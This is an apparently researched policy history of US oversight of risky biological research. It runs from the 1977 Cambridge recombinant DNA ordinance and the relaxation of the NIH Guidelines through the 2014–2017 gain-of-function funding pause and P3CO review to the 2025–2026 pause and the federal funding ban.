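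The board reported on December 21, after the original three months had run out. Its members unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines, with additional requirements. Under the board's proposal, each institution would write a safety manual, train all laboratory staff, and add to its biosafety committee a community member who had no ties to the institution and was approved by the city's health board. Laboratories would also have to use weaker organisms than NIH required for some work, try to detect whether those organisms had survived in their staff, and report any unusual illness to the city.

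Vellucci still wanted a total ban and proposed one as an amendment, which failed. On February 7, 1977, the council passed the ordinance 9–0, with the mayor voting for it.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to all recombinant experiments in the city, whoever paid for them. It created a permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review every proposal and visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility. The council prohibited the most hazardous class of experiments that NIH permitted. If NIH later lowered an experiment's containment level below its June 1976 level, Cambridge laboratories could use the lower level only with the committee's approval.

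The table compares these terms with those of the NIH Guidelines and of the interim bill that Zimmerman described.

| | NIH Guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | House interim bill, 1978 (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Scientists with NIH money, and soon those with other federal grants | Everyone doing recombinant research in the city | Everyone in the country, public or private |
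| Penalty | Loss of funding | $200 a day and possible closure | Loss of health department grants, a $5,000 fine or a court order |
| Who could relax the precautions | NIH director | City committee, for any level NIH had lowered | Health secretary, by order where the risk was insignificant |
| End date | None | None | Two years after enactment |

### Why a city acted and Congress did not

In Washington, opponents of a law could keep working while the bills sat in committee. In Cambridge, however, five of nine councillors had already voted to stop the higher-containment work, and the mayor wanted to prohibit all of it. The moratorium would have lapsed if the council had done nothing, but the universities could not count on the council to let it lapse. An ordinance offered them a more dependable way to resume the research, and it offered worried councillors legally binding rules rather than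 just a promise.

Cambridge also had far fewer people who could block a rule, because a single nine-member council made the decision. The council did not have to decide whether federal law should override local law, the question that divided the House and Senate.

Timing may have mattered as much as any of this. The council voted in February 1977, before Curtiss's letter, the Falmouth meeting and the scientists' campaign in Congress. If the board had reported a year later, it might have seen less need for extra precautions. The board's unanimity probably helped too, since councillors could tell voters that their neighbours, not Harvard's biologists, had found the research acceptable.

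The city council could use the NIH guidelines instead of writing its own technical standards. This only partly explains why it passed an ordinance, because Congress had the same guidelines available and still failed to pass a law.

Johnson records that several states and other local governments also regulated the research, and Peterson adds that most local ordinances built on the NIH Guidelines instead of replacing them. The National Library of Medicine overlooks these laws in its account of Berg's career, where it states that no federal, state or local controls were enacted. Cambridge is the best-documented case, partly because it was dramatic, but one city is not enough to establish which of these conditions was necessary.

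The ordinance may also have made a federal law harder to pass. The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win* linked Harvard's push for a federal law overriding local rules to anxiety about what Cambridge had done, although the university declined to comment. If that link is right, local regulation gave universities a reason to want a kind of national law that supporters of local regulation would not accept.

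The city's rules kept up with the industry, unlike the NIH rules for companies. In 1980 the council revived the dormant review board to consider commercial manufacturing (McKibben, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, 1980), and in 1981 it extended the regulations. During that debate Councillor Sandra Graham argued that private industry could not be left to regulate itself (The Harvard Crimson, *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*). The ordinance is still in the city code, though its procedure is more relaxed in at least one respect. Since a 1993 amendment, any change NIH makes to its definition of recombinant DNA also applies in Cambridge unless the health commissioner acts within sixty days (City of Cambridge, *Recombinant DNA Ordinance*, 2022).

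### How NIH relaxed its rules

Fredrickson thought the Guidelines needed revision within six months of their publication, but it took him thirty. NIH had promised frequent updates in the 1976 text but included no procedure for making them, so critics could treat every proposed change as an attempt to break the rules. NIH also had to complete its environmental statement and defend itself against two lawsuits. Califano's staff examined the new draft closely and held a second public hearing in September 1978, after the one NIH had held the previous December. Meanwhile, researchers needed NIH's approval before making any change to a project.

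The revised Guidelines took effect in January 1979. NIH exempted many experiments, relaxed the precautions for others and returned some responsibility to the institutions. It also set up a procedure for further changes, with public notice, an open committee meeting and a final decision by the director. Califano added 14 members to the committee, six of them from outside biology.

NIH then relaxed its guidelines quickly. In January 1980 it lowered the physical precautions for many experiments with the laboratory strain of bacteria that scientists used in about 80% of studies. It lowered them further that November, and in July 1981 it exempted work with that strain altogether.

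In April 1981 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and a colleague proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The NIH committee debated versions of the idea for almost a year, then voted 17–3 in February 1982 for an alternative that simplified the rules but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. By then most of the original precautions had gone, but NIH could still withdraw a grant from anyone who ignored the rest. Keeping that power proved useful when researchers began putting recombinant genes into human patients, because the committee could adapt an existing system to review their plans.

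LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the committee, estimated in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee together set research back by two or three years at most. He gave no calculation, and because he admired the process, he had some reason to keep the figure low. The estimate can't be checked, since no one knows how research would have gone without the pause. It also covers the rules as well as the moratorium, and Walters identified the lack of a procedure for revising the rules as perhaps the main problem of 1976 to 1978. If he was right, a large part of the delay came after the pause, from rules that NIH could not easily change in response to new evidence.

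### Self-government, or a narrow agenda

The pause ended in under two years with enforceable conditions for most of the people doing the research. This is better supported than the broader praise for Asilomar. Admirers see scientists who stopped work before anyone had been hurt, wrote sensible rules and loosened them as they learned more. Berg has suggested that the technology's later success owes much to that early caution. Some of the praise rests on the absence of accidents, which is weak evidence. By the late 1970s most experts believed that the feared epidemics had never been likely, so the laboratories might have had the same record without rules.

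Critics object first that the organisers limited the agenda to how to do the experiments safely, leaving out whether to do them, how armies might use them and who would profit. The invitation list was also narrow. The organisers invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard microbiologist who belonged to Science for the People, but when he could not come they turned down the younger member he suggested in his place. Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. A commercial race was already beginning while the public discussion was about safety. Yi notes that Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and that Berg knew about the effort.

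The narrow agenda probably also made it possible to end the pause. If ending it had required agreement on whether people should redesign organisms, the pause might never have ended, because a committee cannot settle that question the way it can decide which laboratory needs an airlock. But the narrow agenda also left questions of ownership and social effect largely unanswered while universities and companies took positions that were hard to reverse.

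The second complaint is that scientists kept regulators out. They much preferred oversight by NIH to oversight by agencies with real regulatory powers, such as the Food and Drug Administration. But NIH paid for most of the research and wanted it to succeed, which the biochemist Erwin Chargaff called an irreconcilable conflict of interest. Walters saw good theoretical reasons to separate funding from oversight, but he thought the arrangement had worked, in part because the committee met in public and published its records.

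This objection seems the stronger of the two because it points to a definite gap. The scientists who campaigned against legislation left the rules with a funder, so no binding national rule covered companies just as commercial work was about to grow. The scientists also may not have needed to fear outsiders so much. In Cambridge, nine people with no research experience spent four months on the question and reached nearly the same conclusion as the specialists.

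### The 2026 draft

Half a century later, NIH is replacing the Guidelines. It began the process in September 2025, held six regional listening sessions and published a draft on August 19, 2026. The largest change in coverage is that any NIH funding, not only funding for recombinant research, would bring all of an institution's laboratory research with biohazards under the policy, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026).

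Institutions' biosafety committees would be able to lower the precautions for moderate-risk agents without asking NIH, but NIH would still make the first decision on the most dangerous ones. In return, according to NIH, each institution would need the agency's approval of a written assurance every four years and would have to post all its incident reports on a public website. Today, outsiders have to file a freedom of information request to see the reports that institutions send to NIH.

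A company with no NIH money would remain outside the policy. NIH asked the public how to encourage such organisations to comply voluntarily. Compliance was also voluntary for industry when Johnson described it in 1982.

The comment period closed on October 19. NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final policy for publication in fall 2026, but NIH does not appear to have published it by early December. The new policy would take effect six months after publication, so the current Guidelines will probably stay in force until at least mid-2027.

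## Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017: a funding pause that ended in case-by-case review

The US government's first pause on gain-of-function research lasted 38 months and ended with a procedure for reviewing risky grant proposals one at a time. Over the next seven years, the procedure placed enforceable conditions on two grants and prevented federal funding of the riskiest work in two other projects. But the agency that funded the research also chose which proposals the reviewers saw, and the procedure did not cover privately funded research.

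The U.S. government explained in November 2014 that gain of function, in the broad sense, means any modification that gives a biological agent a new or stronger activity. This definition covers much routine biology. The policy debate is about a small part of it, research that might produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Officials have redefined that part several times, and many disputes over oversight are about what it should include.

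### From a dispute about publishing to a pause

The argument began in 2011 with NIH-funded studies of whether H5N1 bird flu could gain the ability to spread between mammals. People disagreed about whether publishing the results would help someone misuse them, and whether the work should have gone ahead given the risk of accidental release (Congressional Research Service, *Global Pandemics*, 2022). The government took the publishing question to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory committee. The board reviewed revised versions of the papers in a closed session in March 2012 (NSABB, 2012), and journals published them that year.

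Officials responded to the funding question by adding a review rather than halting funding. In February 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, set up a special review for proposed research likely to make H5N1 transmissible among mammals, according to *History of Research Oversight Policies* by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the part of HHS that coordinates this oversight. When the pause began in 2014, HHS therefore already had a small version of the system that would end it almost five years after the review was created.

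A run of accidents changed officials' minds. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed. In July, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. Both incidents appear in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. According to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*, CDC had also shipped bird flu virus that may have exposed laboratory workers, and on July 11 it stopped shipping high-hazard material.

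None of these accidents involved the H5N1 studies, but they mattered to the argument because they showed that trained staff at federal laboratories could lose track of dangerous material, and a similar mistake with an enhanced virus could be much worse. In *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), NIH cited the accidents as background to the pause.

### What stopped and what continued

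From October 17, 2014, the government withheld new money from projects that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them by the respiratory route. The pause covered all strains of influenza, including mild ones. Researchers could continue computer modelling, most surveillance, and tests that were unlikely to make naturally occurring viruses more dangerous.

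The pause affected work already under way differently depending on how it was funded. The U.S. Government stopped the covered work it had contracted for, but only asked both grant holders and scientists who had no federal money to pause voluntarily.

Published counts of the affected projects differ, and the later figure of 21 is probably better than the earlier 18. The U.S. Government gave the figure of 18 in November 2014, based on NIH's first list of projects that the pause might cover, and officials warned that it could change. GAO later reported that NIH had identified 21. NIH's director, Francis Collins, also used 21 when he announced the end of the pause, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

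The counts of exemptions differ too. The Congressional Research Service reports that seven of 18 projects received one, while Collins said that NIH eventually funded ten of 21 this way. Both counts leave 11 projects without an exemption, so NIH may have added three projects to its list and later exempted all three, although this is only a guess. Officials let roughly two-fifths to half of the projects go ahead before any new policy existed.

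Scientists applied for these exemptions through the official in charge of their grant or contract, and the head of the agency decided in writing. Although the default during the pause was in theory no funding, the process was closer to case-by-case review by the funder. This gave scientists with the most urgent projects less reason to press for a permanent rule.

### Three years of deliberation

The government asked NSABB to advise on how to assess the risks and benefits and to recommend how officials should evaluate proposals. The board spent its first months on the assessment method and unanimously approved its *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research* on May 5, 2015. The original schedule had called for finished recommendations by then.

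NIH commissioned the assessment from an outside contractor, Gryphon Scientific, and also commissioned a separate ethical analysis. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), the firm's principal investigator described an eight-month study in three parts. The team estimated accident risks numerically and security risks partly numerically, and assessed the benefits separately. In each case it looked at how much the risk changed when scientists worked with a modified virus instead of the natural one. This comparison could show which kinds of work added the most risk, but officials still had to decide how much added risk to accept.

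NSABB discussed a draft of its *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) in January 2016, took it to a National Academies symposium in March and met to finalise it on May 24. According to GAO, the board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research carried risks serious enough to justify more oversight. For that subset, it recommended a review by experts from several fields before any funding decision. It also urged the government to consider ways of overseeing such work in the United States, whoever funded it.

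The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) turned the advice into guidance on January 9, 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) left the pause in place, but each agency could lift its own by adopting a review of the kind OSTP described. The guidance was "not binding on agencies" and came with no extra money for reviews.

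HHS took another 11 months to publish its *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), usually called P3CO, for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight". NIH lifted the pause the same day, December 19, 2017. The advisory work, planned for six months, and the policy, planned for three, had each taken about 19 months.

In 2022 HHS appeared to be the only agency that had built a review of this kind, according to the Congressional Research Service. On a literal reading of OSTP's terms, the pause therefore remained in force at every other agency. This had little practical effect, since HHS was also the only agency that had reported funding such research.

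Tom Inglesby, who directed the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease research centre, that he would have preferred to see the framework working before the moratorium ended (*Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). But the government could end the pause once it had a policy, without showing that the policy worked. Withholding funding until HHS had completed a few reviews would have let officials find faults while they still had a strong reason to fix them.

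### How a proposal reached the reviewers

The new framework could apply to any pathogen, while the pause had covered only three kinds of virus. But the framework covered only research that produced an enhanced pathogen likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. HHS left out natural pathogens, however dangerous, and pathogens that scientists modified for surveillance or vaccine production. A project that made a mild strain of influenza somewhat more harmful could therefore fall under the pause but not under the framework.

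A proposal went through five steps.

1. Peer reviewers scored it for scientific merit. If they noticed that it might involve an enhanced pathogen, NIH staff recorded the fact, but it did not affect the score, according to NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017).
2. Officials at the part of NIH that might pay for the work checked whether it fell under the framework. At the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the main funder of such research, a programme officer looked first and a committee then decided.
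3. If NIAID "reasonably anticipated" that the project would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to a review group at HHS. Otherwise the review group never saw it.
4. The group considered the risks, benefits and safety plan against eight criteria. These included whether the risks were justified compared with the benefits, whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well, and whether the laboratory could respond to an accident.
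5. The group made its recommendation, and NIAID decided whether to fund the work and on what terms. NIAID then had to report its decision to HHS and OSTP.

The reviewers could recommend funding the work as proposed, funding it with changes to the experiments, funding it with added safety measures, or not funding it. If a proposal failed any of the criteria, they had to recommend against funding. NIAID could legally ignore any recommendation.

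Scientists could also avoid the review by changing their plans. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that NIAID's committee let them remove or modify the work in question, or submit a new proposal. Such changes may have reduced risk without a formal refusal, but they also make the number of reviews a poor measure of the framework's total effect.

### Four projects

The review group considered four projects while the framework was active, and ASPR's *Research Reviews* lists the outcomes.

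| Project | Referred to HHS | Review group's finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two avian influenza projects that had passed peer review in 2013 | 2018 | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019, with conditions |
| Influenza research and surveillance centres | 2019 | Accounts differ | NIAID funded only the parts without enhanced pathogens |
| Project with no published details | 2024 | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | NIAID funded no part of it |

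How strict the reviewers look depends partly on which account of the 2019 project is right. ASPR's website states that the reviewers found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. GAO and the Congressional Research Service had both reported earlier that the reviewers approved it with extra safety measures, and that the project then switched to methods that did not involve enhanced pathogens. ASPR coordinated the reviews, which counts in favour of its version, but outsiders cannot check because HHS does not publish proposals for work it has not funded. All three agree that NIAID did not pay for the enhanced-pathogen work.

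The two avian influenza projects were the only ones from the 2014 pause to reach the review group. Their funders had redirected the money to other research during the pause, and more than four years passed before NIAID released funds for the original work. It is unclear what happened to the other nine or so projects without exemptions. Some may have ended, and others may have fallen outside the framework's narrower definition. The Congressional Research Service found no public data on how many scientists withdrew a proposal after referral.

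### How binding the framework was

P3CO's coverage was poor because HHS applied it only to individual proposals for HHS money, whereas NIH applies its recombinant DNA Guidelines to whole institutions. A scientist whom NIAID turned down could look for a private funder. Federal law would still restrict the work if it used a "select agent", one of a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, because those rules also apply to private laboratories. HHS had no oversight of private work on other pathogens.

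Scientists who wanted federal money could be denied a grant at the start, and any extra safety measures became terms of the award. GAO examined the two avian influenza grants and found that NIAID had added conditions in line with the reviewers' recommendations, including more frequent or detailed reporting.

The framework's most obvious weakness was that NIAID controlled the exceptions. It decided whether to refer a proposal for review and whether to follow the advice it got back. On the second point, HHS officials told GAO that the National Security Council had concluded, while OSTP was drafting its guidance, that only the funding agency had authority to award money or attach conditions. HHS set no penalty for an agency that failed to refer a proposal.

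The framework was also easy to undo, because HHS had written it as department policy and could revise it without Congress. P3CO was binding on scientists who had accepted a grant with conditions, but it was close to a soft rule for the agency that awarded the grant. The pause had only been a request to privately funded scientists, and they faced no new rule when it ended.

### The argument over P3CO

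Supporters thought HHS was right to keep the review narrow, because most gain-of-function work poses little special danger and a broad review would have slowed a lot of research to catch a few risky projects. Inglesby called the department-level review and the White House's involvement excellent, despite his doubts about the timing. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and one of the best-known critics of the research, called the policy "a small step forward". Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, thought the main benefit was clarity for colleagues whose work had been in limbo.

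Collins played down the change, telling reporters that the policy was "just a way of regularizing the process", since NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these experiments during the pause, according to Scientific American. A supporter could take this as evidence that NIH had been careful all along. It also suggests that the three-year moratorium had changed NIH's practice less than its length implied.

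Some critics objected to the criteria. Lipsitch pointed out that whether a proposal passes the test for safer alternatives depends on how scientists frame their question. If they ask whether a particular natural strain could easily evolve to spread between mammals, only a dangerous experiment can answer with certainty, so the proposal will always pass. He thought such questions were not very useful, because every natural strain is different. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that HHS did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks.

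A more basic problem was that funders screened their own grants. HHS never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people could read it as more likely than not, and others as certain. HHS and CDC officials agreed that the phrase was open to interpretation, while NIH officials thought it was clear enough. NIAID had nevertheless written its own guidance, advising staff to refer a proposal if in doubt.

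A grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation that studied bat coronaviruses with partners including the Wuhan Institute of Virology, shows how much depended on this first decision. NIH kept the grant outside the framework because nobody had shown that the viruses could infect people and it did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to humans. NIH decided this alone, so the review group had no chance to disagree. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, some critics argued that both the 2014 pause and P3CO should have covered the project.

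GAO criticized the unclear standard for referral and the secrecy of the review, but did not accuse NIAID of lacking independence. HHS would not publish the qualifications of the review group's members or explain how they applied the criteria. Officials said that staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research, and that openness could expose applicants' unpublished ideas. Those are good reasons to withhold names and details of proposals, but weaker reasons to withhold general information about members' expertise, which NIH publishes for its ordinary peer reviewers. By December 2025, HHS had not acted on GAO's recommendations on either problem, according to GAO's 2026 report.

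Critics also objected that the policy did not cover privately funded research. OSTP officials told GAO that they had focused on federal money because they understood it to pay for most of this work. That was a reasonable place to start, but neither OSTP nor the National Security Council could tell GAO how much private work there was. OSTP had planned in its 2017 guidance to consider wider coverage after an evaluation due within a year of agencies adopting the policy. Five years after HHS adopted it, the policy still covered only research funded by HHS.

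The small number of reviews fits both sides' accounts. According to GAO, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year between late 2017 and mid-2024 on agents and toxins listed in separate policies on research that others could misuse. Most would not have met P3CO's much narrower definition. The four reviews might mean that the dangerous category is very small, that scientists avoided it, or that funders missed cases. NIAID refused to fund enhanced-pathogen work in two of the four, so referral was not a formality.

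### The policy written to replace it

In January 2020, HHS asked NSABB to review oversight of this research again, and it widened the request in February 2022. In its draft report of January 2023, the board recommended a broader definition that would extend oversight to pathogens that were at least moderately transmissible. The board warned that looking only for pathogens that were both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could miss some dangerous research, as the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* reported.

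In May 2024 OSTP issued a single policy to replace both P3CO and the older policies on research that others could misuse. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) divided the work into two categories. Category 1 covered research whose results someone could misuse to cause serious harm. Category 2 covered P3CO's subject and added work that could turn a pathogen with no pandemic potential into one that had it.

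The 2024 policy would also have extended oversight beyond HHS's focus on a decision before funding. It covered each project from proposal to completion and gave duties to scientists and their institutions as well as funders. It applied to every federal agency that funded such research, so review did not depend on each agency choosing to set up its own process. OSTP issued the policy partly under a provision of a 2023 spending act, which gave the oversight a statutory basis that P3CO had lacked.

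The policy had provisions on privately funded work at institutions that took federal money, but it did not apply to organisations that took none. OSTP allowed a year to prepare before the policy took effect on May 6, 2025. That month, a presidential order directed officials to revise or replace the policy and began a second pause.

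## Gain-of-function research, 2025–2026: a second pause that ended in a funding ban

The US government's second pause on gain-of-function research led to a policy that bars all federal funding for the most dangerous work. President Trump ordered the pause in May 2025, and the White House released the policy in July 2026, almost 11 months after its deadline. The projects NIH had stopped were probably still unfunded in early December 2026, because the pause continues until agencies publish guidance on the policy and set up a new review body.

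### What the order stopped

Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, one day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. Institutions with federal funding had already prepared to follow that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the policy two days after the order.

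From the start, Trump's order banned funding for dangerous gain-of-function research by foreign entities in "countries of concern", such as China, and in any country without adequate oversight. For research in the United States, he called only for a suspension until OSTP wrote a new policy, which it had 120 days to do. An earlier draft had reportedly banned funding for domestic work too (Britschgi, 2025, *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*). The final order left open whether domestic work would resume.

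The definition was much broader than in 2014, when the pause covered only influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The White House listed seven outcomes, including greater harm, easier spread, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct pathogen. The suspension applied to research that sought or achieved any of them and "could result in significant societal consequences". Research on any infectious agent or toxin could qualify, so whether a project was suspended depended largely on how officials judged its consequences.

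Agencies could cut off violators' funding, bar them from new grants for up to five years, and treat one scientist's violation as a violation by the whole institution. Agency heads could make exceptions to the suspension, but they had to report each one to OSTP's director for review.

NIH stopped accepting applications for covered research on May 7. On June 18, it announced that it would terminate the foreign projects and suspend the others.

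### Disputes over the list of projects

In July 2025 NIH suspended about 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 that concerned the disease. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak, according to a *Science* article that Huxiu republished in Chinese (2026). Other suspended projects studied human antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly. ASM (2025), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, told NIH in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions were holding back treatments and diagnostics.

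People who wanted tighter controls disliked the list too. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers biologist who had criticised P3CO, told Britschgi that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and avian flu viruses met the definition but were missing from the list. He accused NIH's virology staff of having "nullified" the order by failing to report those projects.

NIH gave its account in a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. The director's office had asked NIAID for every project that could fall under the definition. NIAID staff drew up a list, then cut the projects they judged didn't qualify. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. If this account is right, NIH preferred to stop too many projects at first, which helps explain the tuberculosis grants. It doesn't explain why so few virology projects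 appeared. Ebright's accusation would, but he inferred it from what the list left out.

In a letter to the White House, Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension, according to Treatment Action Group. NIH seems to have stopped few of them. A year later, *Science* reported that the original 40 projects were still on hold and that NIH had added at least a few more.

### The missed deadline

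OSTP missed its 120-day deadline for the policy, September 2, 2025. The pause was to last until the policy was ready, so the delay prolonged it. Scientists with suspended grants could not sue under Trump's order to make OSTP finish, because a standard clause in it gave nobody the right to enforce it in court.

Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist, reviewed drafts of the policy as an NIH contractor until he lost the post in August. He told Britschgi that there was no practical reason to miss the deadline. The arguments he saw were about how much of the review process to make public and whether agencies could bypass it on national security grounds. Ebright suspected that opposition inside NIH had made its director, Jay Bhattacharya, more cautious. Britschgi suggested that the responsible officials might have been busy. OSTP was also writing the administration's AI policy, and the health secretary,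 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., was involved in disputes over vaccines. OSTP did not respond to Britschgi's request for comment, so outsiders have little basis for choosing among these explanations.

Officials who opposed the research had no urgent need for a policy because a halt was already in force. Ebright and Nickels also opposed the research, but they were impatient for a policy. They believed NIH was still funding the most dangerous projects, so they saw the suspension as a poor substitute for a permanent rule.

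### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The White House released the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on July 28, 2026, although the document is dated July 20. The policy divides the federally funded research it covers into four categories.

| Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potentially dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed if a review body finds that it does not belong in the first category |
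| Life-science research in countries of concern, or abroad with institutions or individuals of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky life-science research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after the agency assesses the threat and the institution's ability to oversee the work |

The first two categories differ in how likely a dangerous outcome is. Research is "dangerous" if it could seriously harm society and it seeks or achieves one of the seven outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one. It is potentially dangerous if experts would expect such an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". The government explains "non-trivial likelihood" but not "substantial risk", although the difference between them determines whether it will never fund the research or may fund it after review.

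A footnote adds to the uncertainty. In it, the government acknowledges that some of this research will help produce medical countermeasures, and it wants officials to weigh that benefit against the possible harm. One official could treat the ban as absolute for any project that might cause serious harm, while another could cite the footnote to decide that a useful project falls outside the definition.

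The ban also covers the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Some scientists think it is too early to prohibit that work, according to *Science*. Agencies may still fund purely computational biology unless it involves an entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will convene a group to monitor the use of AI in the field.

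### Who reviews the research

Before applying for federal money, scientists must state in writing whether their project is dangerous or potentially dangerous. If it may be either, they assess its risks and benefits with a committee of at least five experts at their own institution. The funding agency then checks the statement. If the agency wants to fund a potentially dangerous project, it sends a fuller assessment to a single government-wide review body. The body should respond within 90 days, or within 30 for some emergencies and national security projects, though the ban still applies to them.

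This partly fixes the main fault of P3CO, under which HHS's reviewers saw only the proposals that NIAID chose to refer. The new body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists reported no dangerous work, so it could find what a funder missed. It must also publish its members' names, whereas HHS would not even describe its reviewers' qualifications.

Bhattacharya wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer grade their own homework, according to *Science*. That describes the review better than the final decision, because the review body makes a recommendation and the agency still decides whether to award the money. The audits are also optional.

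### Duties and penalties

Institutions that receive federal life-science money have 180 days to set up the expert committee and appoint an official to certify their applications. They must also train their researchers every year. A scientist whose federally funded work may have become dangerous must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise an unexpected result can lead to a loss of funding.

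The most severe penalty may come from a clause that Trump required in every life-science grant and contract and that the 2026 policy keeps. Recipients must agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover triple damages from people who knowingly make false claims for federal money. A university that knowingly certified a prohibited project as safe could therefore owe more than the grant was worth. Private whistleblowers, including the university's own employees, can sue on the government's behalf.

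The ban applies only to federal money. A university with federal life-science grants must look for privately funded dangerous work in its laboratories and report it each year to its main federal funder. The U.S. Government "strongly encouraged" such universities to plan how to stop this work but did not require it. On this point the policy is weaker than the recombinant DNA Guidelines, which cover private projects at any institution that receives NIH money for recombinant DNA research. Organisations with no federal money do not have to report, though the government warned that poor oversight could count against them if they later apply for federal funds.

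### Waiting for guidance

The suspension remains in force despite the policy's release. NIH cannot process the projects it flagged, including any the review body approves, until the suspension lifts.

The review body was due by October 26, 2026, according to *Science*. The deadline for guidance is less clear, because the policy gives agencies 120 days in one section and 180 in another. NIH adopted the 120-day deadline, which passed in November, while the 180-day deadline falls in January 2027. No agency appears to have issued guidance by early December, so NIH has probably missed its deadline.

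### Reactions to the policy

In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research and presented it as fulfilling a promise from his confirmation hearing. Supporters of a ban can argue that the earlier reviews always allowed a funder to convince itself that the benefits were large enough.

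ASM objected that the categories were so broad that stopping work in them would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to pay for safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the government intended to "put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

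Gronvall also pointed out that researchers often cannot predict a result, which is why they do the experiment. This is a good objection to penalising people who fail to recognise unexpected danger, but a weaker objection to refusing to fund projects intended to make a pathogen more dangerous.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, told *Science* that the possible ways of implementing the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The 2025 suspensions suggest that the policy could be both. Under a similar definition, NIH stopped work on tuberculosis and, if Ebright is right, kept funding dozens of more dangerous virus projects. Guidance could prevent a repeat, but only if it gives officials a clearer test than the policy does.

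### Why the two pauses ended differently

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Began | October 2014 | May 2025 |
| Research covered | Certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Work with any infectious agent or toxin that could lead to one of seven outcomes |
| Time allowed for a policy | Under a year | 120 days |
| Time taken | 38 months | Almost 15 months |
| When the policy appeared | NIH lifted the pause the same day | The pause continued until guidance and a review body were in place |
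| Riskiest work | Eligible for funding after review | Not eligible for federal funding |
| Private research | No new rule | Annual reporting by institutions with federal life-science money |

Both pauses were conditional and applied to federal funding, so those features can't explain why the first ended in case-by-case review and the second in a ban. The outcomes differed because different people wrote the policies and wanted different things from them.

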